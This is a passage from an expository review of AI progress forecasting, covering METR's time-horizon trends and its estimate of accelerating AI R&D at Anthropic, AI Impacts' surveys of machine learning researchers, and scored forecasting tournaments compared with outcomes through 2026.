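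Three of the four measures had clearly sped up. Two separate straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the analysis supports a speed-up but not a precise rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, followed a single straight line. It gives models only five attempts and no tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training, but it also had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

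The timing suggests that reasoning models caused the acceleration, but it can't show which part of the change mattered, because over the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and let them use more compute per question.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another, which is an objection to measuring speed this way. If a step from 140 to 150 on an index is a bigger achievement than one from 130 to 140, a straight line hides an acceleration. If it is a smaller one, an upward curve may hide a slowdown. Fithian's result is an example. The time horizon is less exposed to this objection than an abstract index because hours have a meaning outside the test, but an extra hour of task length still isn't a fixed amount of ability.

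### Work without a checkable answer

The measures that sped up are mainly programming and mathematics problems, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. METR's November report therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports both results. METR had earlier found that agents' success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests, because code can pass every test and still be unfit for use.

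Progress on such work may still be fast, since METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though starting from different levels. But a time horizon of a week on well-defined software tasks is weak evidence about how much of a manager's or scientist's work a model could take over.

### Progress inside Anthropic

Published results also leave out the models that companies use internally. METR got a rare look at these models in 2026, when Anthropic let METR's staff examine internal data for eleven weeks. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

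Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

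Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that other companies may tune their models more to the benchmarks. The conclusion depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump, with the model Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

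METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

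If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose half of past progress came from better methods and half from more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If output grows with the square root of each, tripling it with the same compute for experiments requires nine times as much work.

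Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are similar, but their agreement is only weak support for either. Cotra's depends on a very simple economic model, and the staff's depends on their own judgment of how much AI helps them, which people are poor at estimating, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed.

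## Surveys of machine learning researchers

The longest record of experts' predictions comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions stayed almost the same, so the answers show how opinion changed.

### Dates for human-level machines

The surveys asked about two distant events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

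The survey team fitted a curve to each researcher's three data points, each a year and a probability, and then averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reaches 10% or 50%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
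| 50% chance of full automation of labour | about 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2016 and 2022 the team invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which also recalculated the 2022 survey's date for HLMI, first published as 2059. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* noted that the expected wait for HLMI had fallen from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 37 in the 2022 survey, but that six of those eight years had passed between the surveys.

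Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in late 2019, again of NeurIPS and ICML authors. It drew 524 replies, a response rate of about 17%. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Their definition was a little easier to meet, since machines only had to do "almost every" task people can do now. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that wording changes like this make much of the 2019 data hard to compare with the other surveys. The most useful data came from a small group who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. BERT and GPT-2 had come out in the meantime, and there is no sign that these researchers expected human-level machines sooner as a result.

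AI Impacts ran its fourth survey at the end of 2024, with 1,580 respondents. It released the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, in September 2026.

### The jump between 2022 and 2023

The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next one took place in October 2023, after the release of GPT-4. The forecast date for HLMI had moved by one year in the six years before the 2022 survey, but it moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the two surveys. The forecast date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier in the same fourteen months.

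The larger pool of respondents doesn't explain the change. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. The definitions hadn't changed either. Chance is also unlikely to explain the change, at least for full automation of labour. Among respondents asked to name a year for each probability, a drop that large would appear in only about one in 200 samples if opinion had stayed the same.

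So researchers had probably changed their minds, and the timing suggests that the new chatbots were the reason. But their forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average shift was one year. Perhaps ChatGPT affected forecasts of HLMI more because it showed that one program could do many kinds of work. Researchers may also hold their opinions about the 2050s loosely, so one eventful year can change their forecasts a lot.

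Other long-range opinions barely changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of HLMI. Most respondents in each survey also gave at least about even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years.

Grace and colleagues also asked what had driven progress in AI. Respondents imagined that one of five inputs had been half as large over the past decade and estimated how much less progress there would have been. They thought a slower fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most, and less effort by researchers or less progress in algorithms the least. But the differences were modest, and an unusual number of people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. The ranking agrees with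 the statistical estimate by Ho and colleagues that scale explains most of the improvement in language models. But respondents may have absorbed the common view in their field, so their answers are weak additional evidence.

### Predicted dates and what happened

Each respondent also gave dates for a few specific tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The table shows when researchers thought each task would have an even chance of being feasible. The 2016 dates are calculated from the median answers listed by Levermore (2023), who scored that survey. In 2023 researchers gave most tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and Grace and colleagues list the exceptions.

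| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 2026 | 2033 or earlier | Yes, by early 2023 |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 2023 | 2033 or earlier | Probably in 2023 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US top 40 | 2026 | 2033 or earlier | Unclear |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | 2021 | 2033 or earlier | Not by early 2023 |
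| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2033 or earlier | Not by early 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2033 or earlier | Yes, in 2025 |
| Prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2066 | 2045 | Yes, in 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 | Yes, in September 2026 |

Several of these verdicts depend on interpretation. Levermore judged in February 2023 that no program could yet write the essay. A month later OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on a national American history exam for high-school students, which includes essays. In November 2025 an AI-made song topped a US chart of country music downloads, but topping that chart takes far fewer buyers than reaching the top 40. The 2016 wording on theorems required the machine to think of the theorems itself, while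 most of the famous results of 2026 settled conjectures that people had posed.

Researchers may have changed their forecasts more for writing fiction than for any other task. In 2016 the median researcher expected a machine to write a New York Times bestseller in 30 years. In 2023 the median forecast was about seven years, according to IT Brew (2024).

The 2022 survey's forecasts became outdated the fastest, because respondents put several years away some tasks that ChatGPT did within months. They expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, although Codex had solved more than a quarter of a set of short Python problems on its first try in 2021. The wording of the question may partly explain these late forecasts. The team kept all the tasks from 2016, whether or not a machine had since done them, and asked how many years it would take until each was feasible. This implies that the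 task isn't feasible yet, and a respondent who hadn't followed language models closely had little reason to answer "zero".

### Levermore's score for the 2016 survey

Levermore checked the forecasts for all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. A task counted as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so he compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what labs had publicly achieved after six and a half. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always giving 50%.

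His method can be reproduced from the median answers. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had been asked about, with a minimum of 10%. If they gave a task a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted that as a 10% forecast.

| Forecast | Tasks | Feasible in time | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
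| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from six tasks that counted as 10% forecasts but happened. One was making a video from a photograph. The other five involved speech, text or code, where progress came sooner than the researchers expected: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining moves in a game. The four tasks that had a 50% chance but did not happen were in games and robotics, where progress came later than the researchers expected: StarCraft, the video game Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry.

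Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. When he randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score was 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks would come first.

That reading is generous, because a person who knew that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, but not which ones, could have given every task a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. The researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace right, since they didn't know the total in advance. Their knowledge of the individual tasks added little to their score, although the rounding works against them. The count of ten is also uncertain, and Levermore's 90% interval runs from 7 to 15.

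Progress on two of the tasks was faster than the median researcher expected in 2016. That researcher gave the Putnam task a 10% chance by 2031 and the theorem task a 10% chance by 2026, and both had happened by 2026. A score calculated in early 2023 would have penalised those forecasts very little, because they gave low probabilities to events that had not yet happened.

### A famous open problem by 2054

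The least accurate forecast was about mathematics and came from the most recent survey. According to Todd, the median respondent in December 2024 thought that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts released the survey report. Under the definition of "feasible", the task may have been feasible as early as autumn 2025, less than a year after respondents made the forecast.

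The respondents had seen signs of progress. DeepMind's systems had come within a point of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad five months before the survey, and OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024. Yet the new date, 2054, was no earlier than the date from the 2023 survey, 2050. The two figures may come from different ways of combining answers, so the apparent four-year delay means little.

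Experts were also divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 panel in which one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 and another quarter gave 30%. Reporting only the median hides such differences, including the forecasts of those who correctly anticipated progress.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. The most common choices were computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. However, AI then improved fastest in programming and mathematics. The respondents knew these jobs first-hand, which may have made them more aware of the difficulties than people in other fields would be.

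### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 researchers expected full automation of labour to come 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Yet machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation should come at most slightly later than HLMI.

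Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents expected the full automation of labour to come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the labour question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and thinking about real jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also not have considered physical work until they read the word "occupation", or may have estimated when employers would replace workers instead of when they could.

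A second effect comes from how respondents are asked to express their uncertainty. Half of them named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability of the event within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023. The median respondent who was asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Among those given fixed periods, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The difference was far greater for full automation of labour. Respondents who named a year put the 50% point 70 years away, while those asked for the chance within 50 years said 10%.

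The effect on specific tasks is less consistent. Levermore compared the two versions for ten tasks in the 2016 survey. Fixed periods led to later forecasts for five, earlier forecasts for two and the same forecasts for three.

Nobody knows which version of the question gives better forecasts, so the survey team gives both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between groups whose answers differed because they were asked different versions. The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more reliable than the date itself, because both surveys used the same mix of questions. In 2023, even the respondents asked about fixed periods, who gave later dates, expected HLMI sooner than the combined sample had in 2022.

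### Turning thousands of answers into one date

The team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points, but each respondent supplied three. The fitting program minimised the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities, which treats a gap of five percentage points at 95% the same as one at 50%, even though the gap at 95% is a much bigger change of belief. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cuts the chance of it not happening by then from 10% to 0.02%. Such errors nearly cancel out over the whole sample, and curves that pass through all three points give almost the same combined result.

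The method of combining the curves matters more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of an event happening by 2040 at 2%, 5% and 80%. Their mean is 29% and their median is 5%. AI Impacts used the mean. A minority who are confident the event will happen soon can raise the mean in the early years, and a minority who firmly doubt it will happen can lower the mean in later years. Adamczewski preferred the median, though with very little confidence that it was better, and also merged the questions about tasks and occupations.

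| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The second row gives 2110 rather than the published 2116 because Adamczewski reran the analysis. The same survey answers can support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. He found that the HLMI date had received much more publicity than the date for labour, so most people who have heard of the survey know only the earliest of the three dates.

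He recommends reporting a range and the extent of disagreement. The middle half of respondents gave full automation, by either definition, a 1% to 60% chance by 2048. For some forecast years, the answers on labour cluster near 0% and near 100%, with few people in between, so an average matches almost nobody's opinion.

### Who replies

About 85% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey did not take part. One reader, commenting on Grace's 2024 post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the related concern that surveys of AI researchers attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

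Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the invitations mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents were offered $50. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so not many people left after discovering what the survey was about. A similar survey by another team, with 53% more respondents, had a response rate of only 4%.

Much of the argument has been about a different result, the median estimate of a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. Grace points out that activists can't have produced this figure, because respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%.

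There is less evidence on dates. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, at 84% of the average rate, and expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others. Correcting for this would make the combined date slightly earlier. But the team could compare respondents with non-respondents only on characteristics it could look up, such as sex and place of study, so the non-respondents' views on HLMI are unknown.

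Survey results may depend more on who is invited than on who replies. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, and researchers can publish a conference paper without any contact with the largest models. People at the leading companies expect much more from AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff thought that AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's employees have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to join an AI company.

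Opinions about how fast AI should advance have probably changed as well. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models. The questions differ, so the two results don't show how much opinion changed.

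### Is a researcher a good forecaster?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research but are not known to be skilled at forecasting. Specialists in other fields have often predicted poorly. The answers vary so widely that many of them must be far from the truth. Respondents also seem unaware of how much they disagree. When asked how their own view of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) compared with that of the typical AI researcher, 44% said they did not disagree much and only 10% said they disagreed a lot.

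The average of many poor guesses can still be accurate if the errors point in different directions. This partly happened with the tasks from 2016. Language tasks were achieved earlier than forecast and robotics tasks later, and the total number of successes was about right. On mathematics, nearly everyone erred in the same direction, which averaging can't correct. The respondents also had little reason to work hard on their answers. The survey took about fifteen minutes, the respondents together covered dozens of topics, and they were paid the same however careful their guesses were.

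Other forecasters make these mistakes too. Todd compared forecasts from 2025 and 2026 with what happened and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, but their forecasts were closer than those of superforecasters, the generalists with the best records on geopolitical questions.

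## Forecasting tournaments and scored probability forecasts

Todd could compare AI experts with superforecasters because both groups had answered questions with exact outcomes and deadlines. AI Impacts' surveys asked when a machine would be able to write a school essay that gets high marks, and paid every respondent the same. For the same question, a forecasting tournament's organiser would specify the exam, the required mark, the closing date and the rule for doubtful cases, and would pay more to people whose probabilities proved accurate.

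The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 with money from IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who ranked in the top 2% in one year of that tournament or later did very well on the website Good Judgment Open. The tournament and the website both dealt mainly with geopolitics, so nobody knew whether the skill would carry over to forecasting AI.

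When the answer is a number, such as a test score, forecasters supply a curve that shows how likely they think each value is. A common way to score the curve is

$$S = \log\frac{p(x)}{u(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the outcome, $p(x)$ is the height of the forecaster's curve there, and $u(x)$ is the height of a flat curve that treats every allowed value as equally likely. A forecaster gets a positive score if their curve is higher than the flat one at the outcome, and a large negative score if they treated the outcome as nearly impossible.

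Early AI tournaments had mixed results. In the year to December 2019, the forecasting website Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project, collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions settled by then, clearly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy then funded a larger Metaculus tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy (2023) found that the crowd had narrowly beaten a flat forecast. The crowd's average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions on Metaculus in general. Overall, its forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but AI systems scored higher on benchmarks, and computing power and the number of research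 papers grew more slowly, than the crowd expected. Some of these questions had little to do with AI progress. For example, most machines on the list of the world's fastest supercomputers run scientific simulations.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters had to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000. Steinhardt's own group had created one of the benchmarks, MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems.

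| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Taken together, the forecasters had treated the MATH and MMLU results as almost impossible. The other two results were also surprising, but the forecasters had given them a reasonable chance. Of the four skills, only robustness to deliberately altered pictures improved more slowly than they expected.

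The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. But this coincidence doesn't fully explain the error, because the forecasters had not expected the best score to pass 50% until 2025. Even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt.

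Google built Minerva by training an existing language model on another 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. The model wrote out its steps, attempted each problem many times and gave the most common final answer. Voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ. If 30% of a model's attempts reach the right answer and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the right answer will usually win the vote even though most attempts fail. When the contest opened, the published MATH scores came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Researchers had tried few methods and did not yet know how much written steps and voting could add, so forecasters had good reason to allow for a big jump.

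The forecasters' probability curves were narrow partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide they could be. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, thought the limit might explain why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% interval. He thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Their software had no such limit. They gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50% by 2026, and Minerva reached that level four years early.

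Machine learning researchers would probably have done no better, though few had recorded forecasts. Steinhardt thought his expectations were higher than most colleagues', and he had considered the Hypermind forecasts bold. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

### Better forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the record scores on MATH and MMLU as of June 2023. By then GPT-4 had raised the MMLU record to 86.4%, and a version of it with further training had raised the MATH record to 69.6%. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had been slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts on the same day and did slightly better.

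Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median forecast in July was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining Minerva with Chinchilla would already give 74.2%. They did well on MATH, where their forecast distribution was narrow and included the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from the contest that machine learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year while superforecasters stayed too pessimistic. Two benchmarks are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the first year's "researchers" were mostly people Steinhardt had talked to informally.

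The MATH record also depended on which methods the rules allowed. OpenAI had a method that scored about ten points higher, but it used training data that the rules excluded. In August 2023, after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run programs. Steinhardt's group did not count such results because contestants in these math competitions may not use calculators. Without rules set in advance, forecasters who had predicted 70% and 84% could both have claimed to be right.

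Steinhardt had published his reasoning as well as his numbers, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed several possible improvements in method and expected some to happen. Most did, but he had forgotten that developers would also raise scores by training larger models on more text.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biological threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved the accuracy of other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

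The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
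| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three tests, the percentages are presumably the forecast chances of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many such questions, because high scores would surprise them about as often as low ones. Both groups were well below 50%, the superforecasters much further. But the four questions are closely related, and better mathematical reasoning alone would have affected at least two of them.

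Minerva appeared during the tournament. In the first round, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts substantially in later rounds. The AI experts had expected higher scores from the start, perhaps because some had heard about Minerva before submitting their forecasts.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually, neither beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare disasters that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of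 everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat predicting that the trend would continue.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So general caution about new technology does not explain why the participants underestimated AI.

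The institute had hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

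### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the coming year. Most of the 421 participants came through its newsletter and social media. According to Epoch AI, about three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas the average forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey didn't give HLMI a 50% chance until 2047.

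The starting scores for the benchmarks include those of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024. Participants could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and 111 to 149 people did so, depending on the question. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
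| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

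These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and most intervals on the benchmarks were about as wide as they should have been. (The 86% for OSWorld probably refers to an earlier result of 66%, which Epoch AI later corrected.)

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was close to the final result partly by luck. The median of the forecasts made before o3 came out was about 30% too low, while the median of those made afterward was about 10% too high. Combining them offset the earlier forecasters' excessive caution against the later forecasters' overreaction to one impressive model.

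Cybench was the largest miss among the benchmarks. Some participants did not extend the existing trend, saying only that the tasks were hard. Others were forecasting what companies would announce as well as what models could do. They thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins security contests could also help criminals.

Annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was almost twice the median forecast. The starting value of $4.7 billion was out of date because it was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue grew 4.8-fold.

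The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. Many who thought a higher weapons rating was unlikely doubted that a model could devise a truly new threat. But under OpenAI's rule, a model also qualified for the higher rating if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic training, and the newest model appears to have met that condition.

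### The LEAP panel and the surprises of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025 to follow the same people's forecasts for at least three years. It sends them five or six questions a month. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys. These experts were computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Experts receive about $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as AI Impacts' respondents did.

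For most quantities, panellists give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. Someone whose 25th percentile for a test score is 60% thinks there is a one in four chance that the score will be 60% or lower. These percentiles let the institute measure how unsure each person is as well as how much people disagree. Individual uncertainty and disagreement contributed about equally to the spread of forecasts. Computer scientists, economists and company staff gave similar answers on average, contrary to the common belief that economists are the sceptics.

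The next table compares some of the panel's median forecasts with what happened. The FrontierMath forecast is from mid-2025, and the time horizon is METR's measure for software tasks.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
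| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

Only 23% of the experts had expected a FrontierMath score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. He reports a similar miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. He forecast 23% by the end of 2026, which was well above average, but the best model had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

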